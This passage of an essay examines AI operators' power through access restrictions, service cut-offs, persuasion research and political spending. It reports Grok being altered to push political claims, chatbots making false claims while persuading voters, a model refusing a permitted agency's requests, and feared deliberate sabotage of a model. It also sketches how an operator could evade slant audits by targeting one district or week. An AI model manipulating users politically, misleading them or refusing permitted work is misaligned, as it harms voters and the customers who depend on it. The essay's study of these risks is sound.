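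This is also the second exception written into a contract, since it stops customers from growing into suppliers. The harm depends on how broadly an operator interprets it. A ban on copying a model's abilities leaves the legal-software firm free to sell contract drafting, but a ban on building any competing product might not if the operator decides to draft contracts too. The firm can't know which of its products will count as competing next year.

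Anthropic launched Claude Code, a programming tool, in February 2025, a few months before it cut off Windsurf. OpenAI has a similar tool, Codex. In early 2026 Anthropic released add-ons for legal and other office work, and shares in several legal publishers fell sharply. These moves are not in themselves foreclosure. Customers may get a better or cheaper product, and suppliers in many industries also sell directly to the public.

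The operator can do more harm through its prices than by refusing access. Suppose it still charges the legal-software firm $80 for access but sells its own finished contracts for $95. The firm has another $20 in costs, for a total of $100, so it loses $5 on every contract if it matches that price. The operator's own costs are $30, so it makes $65. Economists call this a margin squeeze, and Microsoft's licence prices for rival clouds raise a similar concern. One test is whether the operator's own product could make a profit if it had to pay what outsiders pay for access, and in this example it could not.

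Flat-rate subscriptions make this check harder. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped OpenCode and other outside programming tools from running on Claude subscriptions, which still worked with Claude Code. Heavy users of the outside tools had to pay by the token, which often cost much more. Anthropic said the tools had imitated Claude Code and caused technical problems. A published subscription price for approved outside tools would have dealt with the imitation without putting those tools at a disadvantage.

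### When the best model isn't for sale

Some restrictions apply to nearly everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before criminals had similar tools. OpenAI offered a model with fewer restrictions on security work to professionals who applied and passed identity checks.

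The security reason is credible, because a model that can find a serious flaw in a widely used operating system is dangerous in the wrong hands, and cancelling an attacker's account doesn't undo the attack. Anthropic was also giving up sales, which a company has little reason to do if it only wants money. But a bank outside the programme had to wait while JPMorgan Chase looked for flaws in its own systems. Selected partners can gain an advantage over their competitors even if the operator doesn't intend it. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it, so outsiders may reasonably wonder how it chose its partners.

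An operator that uses a withheld model in its own products would give up much less. If it kept its best legal model from every legal-software firm and sold contracts drafted by that model, the public would face most of the same risks and the operator would collect the whole $70. Using the model only to find and fix security flaws would be much easier to justify.

### Telling caution from foreclosure

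Jonathan Baker, a former chief economist at the Federal Trade Commission, concludes from two Supreme Court cases that a monopolist breaks the law if it excludes rivals by restricting a cooperative relationship without an adequate business justification. American courts have since become more reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals. Le points out that a 1912 ruling required a railway operator to share the only bridge into St Louis, while a 2004 ruling found that Verizon didn't have to share its network with competing telephone companies. An AI operator with several strong competitors may not count as a monopolist.

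Even where no law applies, an operator's conduct helps show whether it is restricting customers out of caution or to foreclose competition. A cautious operator would restrict every customer that poses the same danger, whether or not the customer competes with it. It would name the danger, use the mildest measure that deals with it, and lift the restriction once the customer has fixed the problem. An operator trying to foreclose competition would be more likely to act when a customer launches a competing product or gets a new owner, and to exempt its own products.

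Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf looks commercial by these standards, and Kaplan made little effort to deny it. The Cursor case is mixed because OpenAI gave specific reasons and later accepted a milder solution, but acted only after a rival had bought the company. Mythos Preview looks most like caution, though Anthropic would have a stronger case if it published its criteria and let any bank or security firm that met them join.

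The telephone equipment scheme of the 1970s is a useful precedent. Bell was right that some devices could damage the network, but it didn't need to be the judge of which ones. Once the FCC set technical standards, a manufacturer could connect any device that met them, whether or not Bell approved. A similar scheme for powerful models would be harder to design, because a customer can pass a security check and misuse a model months later, whereas a telephone behaves much the same after its test. An outside body would have to check customers repeatedly and see evidence that both operators and customers would rather keep secret.

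## Who decides when service is cut off

Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf was a matter between businesses. Suppliers have also cut off, or threatened to cut off, a social network, an army, an oil refinery and an official of an international court. Most of these cases involved email, web hosting or satellite internet rather than AI models. They are still useful evidence about AI, because an operator can cancel a model account in much the same way as an email account.

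| Case | Kind | What stopped | Who mostly got their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | Operator acting alone | Web hosting | Amazon |
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Operator acting alone, perhaps with US influence | Satellite internet in some areas | Elon Musk |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Operator acting alone | Some cloud storage and AI services | Microsoft, though the unit kept its data |
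| International Criminal Court, 2025 | Operator acting for a state | The prosecutor's email | The US government |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Operator acting for a state | Email and office software | Nayara |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | State acting against an operator | Government use of Claude | Undecided |
| Cryptography research, 2026 | State making a request of operators | Possibly some research | Unclear |

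### Operators acting alone

Parler had run on AWS since 2018 and had about 15 million accounts when a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Three days later AWS told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the following night, because Parler had no effective way of removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. AWS said it had been raising the problem for weeks, while Parler said it first heard that it was in serious breach only hours before the suspension.

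Parler sued on 11 January, and ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore its service while the case went on (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). Parler relied on a clause that gave a customer 30 days to fix a breach, but Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately. She also noted that Parler had no free-speech claim against AWS, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies.

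In the meantime Parler had only a bare-bones page, which it ran through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). For weeks, The New York Times (2021) reported, it looked as though the network might not survive. It came back on 15 February with the help of SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*), but users' older posts were missing (SiliconANGLE, 2021, *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host*). Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores (DatacenterDynamics). Apple let it back in that May, after Parler agreed to filter more posts on iPhones.

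Amazon took Parler offline for five weeks, but Parler changed its rules under pressure from Apple. A web host is fairly easy to replace once another is willing to take the customer, whereas iPhone owners had no other practical way to install the app. Both companies acted without a government order, so the case supports the view that operators gain leverage over public life. It is weaker evidence about the power of any single operator, because several companies dropped Parler within the same few days.

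Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink within months of Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on Russian ships. He said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing coverage there without the US government's permission, so the decision may not have been entirely his.

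In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident from late September 2022. According to its sources, Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service, troops lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is right, a supplier who held no public office changed the course of a battle by cutting off service.

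Governments have since gained more say over Starlink. The Pentagon signed a contract in 2023 to pay for some of Ukraine's coverage. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. A year later SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit service there to registered terminals, and Russian troops using smuggled terminals lost their connections.

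Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer under pressure from journalists and its own staff. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was keeping a vast archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Employees had been protesting for months about Microsoft's work for Israel, and some occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians.

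By then the archive was gone. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first story and planned to use AWS instead. An Israeli official said the decision did not harm the army's operations. Microsoft enforced its terms against a government, but it probably didn't stop the surveillance. It learned what was happening from the press. Microsoft says it doesn't look at its customers' content, which is good for their privacy but makes a ban on particular uses hard to enforce.

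### Operators acting for a state

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both accounts can be true, because the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his. Nobody has publicly established whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account. This may not matter much to the question of who gains, because either way an American order ended an official's use of an American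 service in the Netherlands, and no Dutch court had to approve it.

Washington later sanctioned more of the court's officials. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. The court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Even if Microsoft did nothing wrong, it lost a customer that feared being cut off, and only the US government could have removed that fear.

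Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, is 49% owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara argued that Microsoft had applied European law to an Indian customer when neither American nor Indian law required it to. Nayara set up email with Rediff, an Indian company, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the service two days later, before the court ruled, and said it was discussing the matter with the EU.

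Sanctions give operators a reason to cut off more customers than the law requires. Suppose a customer brings in $1 million of profit a year, and the operator's lawyers see a 2% chance that serving it would break a sanctions law and lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $2 million, so the operator does better by dropping the customer, even though serving it is 98% likely to be lawful. Nayara changed this calculation by going to court, because Microsoft then also risked a loss from cutting it off, in a country where Microsoft has thousands of staff and large plans for data centres.

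Both cases support the view that governments gain, but the Indian case also shows a limit to their power. A government's order to an operator is effective when the customer's own country is unable or unwilling to resist it. The court in The Hague has no territory and controls no market that Microsoft needs access to.

### A state acting against an operator

A bitter dispute between Anthropic, an American operator, and its own government became public in February 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance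 of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and keep it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin was struck by the contradiction, since using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

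Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both work for the Pentagon, from renting chips to Anthropic, a much bigger threat than losing a $200 million agreement. Several agencies blocked Claude within hours.

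Two courts have since ruled differently, under different laws. Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law Hegseth had cited did not allow him to order contractors to boycott it. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim that it was retaliatory.

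For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

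A central question in both courts was whether Anthropic could cut off the Pentagon's service, as Musk reportedly cut off Ukraine's. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Once Anthropic hands over a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company can't access, change or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

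The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could deliberately spoil the next model. Lin wasn't persuaded, partly because the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before they use it. The appeals court took the risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work that its contract allowed.

This fear has some basis, although the evidence against Anthropic itself is thin. A model can refuse work while the account stays open. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its requests. Anthropic had to help the agency get a version that suited its work, though nobody suggested malice. Holding its own copy of a model protects a customer only from losing that copy. The customer still depends on the developer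 for the next one, and testing can miss a rare refusal just as a ministry's spot checks can miss a rare omission.

The dispute partly supports all three views of who gains. The government did the most damage. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Pentagon also did well as a customer. Hegseth said it had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

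But a government can hurt an operator badly and still find it hard to do without the operator's best product. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, yet a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". News reports in April said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld from general sale.

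### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into breaking encryption (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. It made the request weeks before it became public.

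The companies responded on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They didn't mention a pause, and they defended the research by quoting a cryptographer's view that slowing it wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

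VandeHei (2026) reported the next day in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). These accounts could both be true, because an agency could ask two companies to hold back on one dangerous subject without slowing AI in general.

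If the companies did stop some work, they were acting for a state, but without an order that a court could review. The government had the authority, but its knowledge of the weaknesses came from the companies, which chose to report them. This fits Bremmer's later idea that the two kinds of power are becoming fused. Customers may also lose part of a service without having an account closed, as when a security researcher's model starts refusing to help analyse a cipher.

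### Compliance that nobody reports

Seven cases are a poor sample, because a cut-off becomes news mainly when somebody objects. Suppose a government makes 100 private requests to operators, who agree to 90 and refuse 10. Journalists hear about one of the 90 and five of the 10, since a refusal is more likely to lead to a public dispute. Anyone who relied on the news would conclude that operators refuse five requests out of six, when they agree to nine out of ten. These numbers are invented, but news coverage is likely to be biased in this direction.

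VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, some of the most important decisions about who can use which model have left no public record, and the dispute over Anthropic's contract is unusual mainly because the company refused.

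Customers' self-restraint is even harder to see. The Pentagon's designation covers defence work, but in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor will stop using Claude even for work the designation doesn't cover, such as payroll. Operators may hold back too. In its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other companies reach the same conclusion, they will agree to those demands before any dispute becomes public.

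Reported cases could also exaggerate how much power operators and governments use. Operators suspend accounts every day for fraud, spam and unpaid bills, and hardly anyone thinks these decisions are political. Millions of customers have never had a serious dispute with a supplier. The cases show what a cut-off can do, but not how likely one is. That would be much easier to estimate if the big operators published counts of the customers they suspended at a government's request, as many already do for government data demands.

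### Who could find a substitute

How long a customer goes without service depends on two things:

gap in service = time needed to replace the supplier − notice

Parler had less than two days' notice, too little to switch providers, and was offline for five weeks. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the Guardian's story and Microsoft's announcement. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can move 8,000 terabytes in about a week, so the unit had plenty of time to move that much data. The Pentagon avoided a gap in service by setting its own six-month timetable, which is also a rough official estimate of how long a very large organisation needs to stop using a model.

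The time needed to replace a service depends partly on how specialized it is. Email is easy to replace, and Khan and Nayara both found new providers quickly. Replacing a whole court's office software takes many months. Ukraine had the hardest problem because no other company had anything like Starlink's network. In March 2025 Poland's foreign minister talked of finding another supplier, but the following month Eutelsat, the main European alternative, had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink.

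It also depends on whether anyone is willing to serve the customer. Many companies could have hosted Parler in January 2021, but for weeks none would do it properly. A customer under American sanctions has a similar problem with every American company. Khan switched to a Swiss email provider and Nayara to an Indian one, and the court chose software it can run without an American supplier. These customers did on a smaller scale what Britain's rivals did when they laid their own cables.

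Models should be closer to email than to satellites in how easily a customer can replace them, provided the customer has already tested a second model that isn't subject to the same order. For a customer with agents running across dozens of systems, the length of the notice period could matter more than the number of rival suppliers. The 30 days' notice that Parler asked for would have cut its time offline from five weeks to about one.

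## Whether supplying answers gives influence over opinion and elections

An operator can also affect politics without cutting off anyone's access. It can change what its users read and think through the answers it supplies, or it can spend money on lobbyists and candidates, which doesn't depend on supplying answers.

### The telegraph and the election of 1876

According to a popular account, Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) helped steal the 1876 presidential election for Rutherford Hayes, the Republican. In this account, the AP slanted its news towards Hayes, and Western Union let his allies read the Democrats' telegrams. Hayes beat Samuel Tilden by 185 electoral votes to 184, although about 250,000 more people had voted for Tilden. The Republican Party had been on good terms with the telegraph industry since the Civil War, and William Henry Smith, a senior AP manager, was a close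 friend of Hayes.

The telegraph was important on election night in 1876. The historian Hoogenboom recounts that Daniel Sickles, a former Union general, wired Republicans in Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Oregon to stay alert because the Democrats were claiming all four states. The New York Times, then a Republican paper, refused to believe Hayes had lost. Shortly after 6 a.m. its managing editor, John Reid, rushed to party headquarters with the news that AP dispatches gave Hayes Florida and Oregon. The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876* adds that Reid demanded that the party order Republicans in three states not to concede, then took the telegrams to Western Union himself and charged them to his newspaper.

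Here Western Union was only selling a service, which the Democrats used too. State boards then threw out enough votes to give Hayes the disputed southern states, including Florida by 45 votes, according to American Heritage. Telegrams from Western Union's files later reached the press and showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the same boards. The leak may not have come from the company, because Congress had subpoenaed the telegrams, so it doesn't prove favouritism even though it hurt only one party. House Democrats set up a committee in 1878 to discredit Hayes's victory, but it found nothing substantial to connect him with wrongdoing (American Heritage).

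Both companies had a motive and an opportunity to help Hayes, but the evidence that they changed the result is weak. Hayes won one state by only 45 votes, so slanted news could have decided it, but so could other factors, such as bad weather.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Researchers can't rerun the 1876 election with neutral news, but they can randomly assign people to use a slanted AI system or not, then compare the two groups. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

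People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Some of them probably accepted its suggestions to finish sooner, but the group's answers to a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's view. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, while 30% noticed when it disagreed.

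The assistant ran on GPT-3, a very old model now, and the experiment covered one topic on one occasion. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, participants' views also shifted towards the assistant's position on other subjects. Most participants were again unaware of the bias, according to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the same research. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because people start by judging the suggestion instead of working out what they think, yet feel in full control because they can always edit the text.

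### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots that argue openly have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved participants' agreement with a political statement by a mean of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up with people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

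Models were most persuasive when they gave facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to give plenty of information shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so an operator that has read years of a user's messages may not gain much from them when it tries to change that user's mind.

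But the claims were often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% otherwise. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent evidence, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

The experiments also bear on who could use this power. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would increase its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so an operator can change a model's persuasiveness considerably with an ordinary update. Outsiders can also make a model more persuasive. When the researchers took a small open-weight model and added a second model to pick the most persuasive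 of at least twelve possible replies, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Operators therefore have no monopoly on persuasive AI, and their main advantage is that people already bring them questions.

Experiments differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor individually tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. The British result probably deserves more weight because the sample was so large. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little.

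### Conversations with voters

People's views on an obscure policy are easier to move than their choice of president. Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, an independent commentary in Nature, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that three rounds of messages moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of this shift remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

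The effect was larger among opponents. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved potential Harris voters by 2.3. Scientific American reports larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and the largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. That fits the British results, since most voters have heard far fewer arguments about psychedelics than about Trump.

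The models also made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. So a model can treat two candidates unequally even when its operator hasn't asked it to.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The newest experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research ten British policy issues. They also recruited professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Nearly 7,000 people took part in the conversations and were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

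The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. Readers couldn't tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

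AI also raised more money than former canvassers for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated chat, while those who talked to the former canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 people, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An operator that wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep persuading people for months or concentrate its efforts just before an election. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

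### From a conversation to an election

A simple estimate of the effect on an election is:

change in a candidate's vote share = share of voters who have such conversations × share of them whose vote changes and stays changed

Suppose a million people vote, and 200,000 of them ask the same slanted chatbot about the candidates. Its answers persuade 3% of them to switch to the candidate it favours, and a third of those are still persuaded on election day. The favoured candidate gains 2,000 votes and the opponent loses 2,000, so the margin moves by 0.4 percentage points. That would decide a very close race but not most races.

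Even this example overstates the effect, because 3 points on a preference scale isn't the same as 3% of votes. A Trump voter who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale where 100 means firm support for Harris still votes for Trump. The example also leaves out everyone else who is trying to persuade the same voters. If a rival chatbot leaned the other way and had as many users, their effects would roughly cancel out.

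The experiments could not measure any of this. Researchers paid participants and assigned them to a chatbot, whereas most people who ask an assistant for a recipe do not want to discuss immigration policy for 14 minutes. Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and nobody presented rival messages during the conversation. Most importantly, no operator was steering all its users. An operator could do so without long debates by slightly changing the answers to questions that people already ask, and the writing-assistant experiments are a closer guide to that kind of influence.

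Hackenburg and colleagues describe another way operators could gain. If both campaigns in an election rely on the same few models, the operators can give one side an advantage by deciding which positions those models can be used to argue for, even if both campaigns have equal access. The researchers also see a possible benefit to groups with little money, because a small charity could afford the kind of persuasion that now takes a team of professionals.

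### What xAI did to Grok

The clearest cases of an operator's changes altering political answers involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on Elon Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours, and xAI stopped it the same day. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission to make it give a particular response on a political topic. It didn't name the person, but promised closer checks and began publishing the instructions.

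In early July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and suspended Grok's written replies that day. It later said the fault had lasted about 16 hours and blamed outdated instructions that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

Smaller changes that month attracted less attention. The New York Times reported that after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and promised to fix the answer, and the next day's version named low birth rates. The newspaper also put dozens of political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. Grok 4, released that week, displayed its searches, and users found that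 it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said it hadn't intended this behaviour and changed the model's instructions within about a week.

These cases show that an operator, or one employee, can change the political answers millions of people receive overnight, but nobody measured whether anyone's opinion changed as a result. The scandal also did xAI little harm with one important customer, the Pentagon, which announced an agreement with the company on 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts. The agreement was the same size as Anthropic's.

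### Would anyone notice a subtler slant?

The May and July failures were so absurd that users noticed them. Most people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment missed a strong slant in text they were helping to write, so ordinary users are unlikely to notice a weak one.

Systematic testing can detect small changes in how often a chatbot favours one side of a question. If an operator raised that share from 50% to 52% of answers, an auditor would need about 9,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical confidence. At a cent an answer, the test would cost less than $200. A change from 50% to 60% would take only about 400 answers from each version. Newspapers and universities could easily afford to run such tests every week on hundreds of questions.

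A determined operator could still evade audits by slanting answers only for accounts in one district, or only in the last week of a campaign, since the auditor might never receive those answers. Auditors could reduce this risk by asking volunteers to donate their real conversations. Publishing a chatbot's instructions also helps, as Grok's July instructions showed, but it doesn't reveal what the operator did in training.

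A detected change in a model doesn't prove bad intent. Models change whenever developers update them, and people disagree about which answers to many political questions are neutral. Auditors' findings are easier to defend when they test for equal treatment, which they can do by asking a model for the best case for each candidate and comparing the length, accuracy and refusals. An open-weight model is easier to audit because the file can't change between the test and the election.

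Engineers might leak a secret change, but the unauthorised edit to Grok in May apparently got past xAI's own checks.

### Lobbying

Operators can try to influence governments more directly. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. OpenAI spent $1.76 million, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a data centre, but they exclude most of what companies spend on think tanks, advertising and lawyers.

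Lobbying can succeed after a public defeat. Several large AI companies wanted Congress to stop states from writing their own AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but it gave the companies part of what the Senate had refused. It's hard to know how much their lobbyists contributed, because the president's advisers already favoured light regulation.

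### Campaign money

The industry's campaign spending in 2026 went mostly through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Of the two dominant networks, Leading the Future opposes strict regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI, while Public First supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic. The operators didn't act as a bloc, and some of their spending was offset by that of their rivals.

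Sledge (2026) tracked this spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law and was running for Congress. He lost in June. Bores said the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Other legislators may also have learned from the spending that writing such a law can hurt them politically, an effect that wouldn't appear in any election result.

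Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group said this broke disclosure rules. Voters find it harder to punish a candidate for taking an unpopular industry's help if they can't tell who paid for the advertisements.

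### The November 2026 results

On 3 November, industry-backed groups lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

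White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, so most of the losing money was probably crypto's. The figures are good evidence that a large budget doesn't guarantee victory, but weaker evidence about the AI industry in particular.

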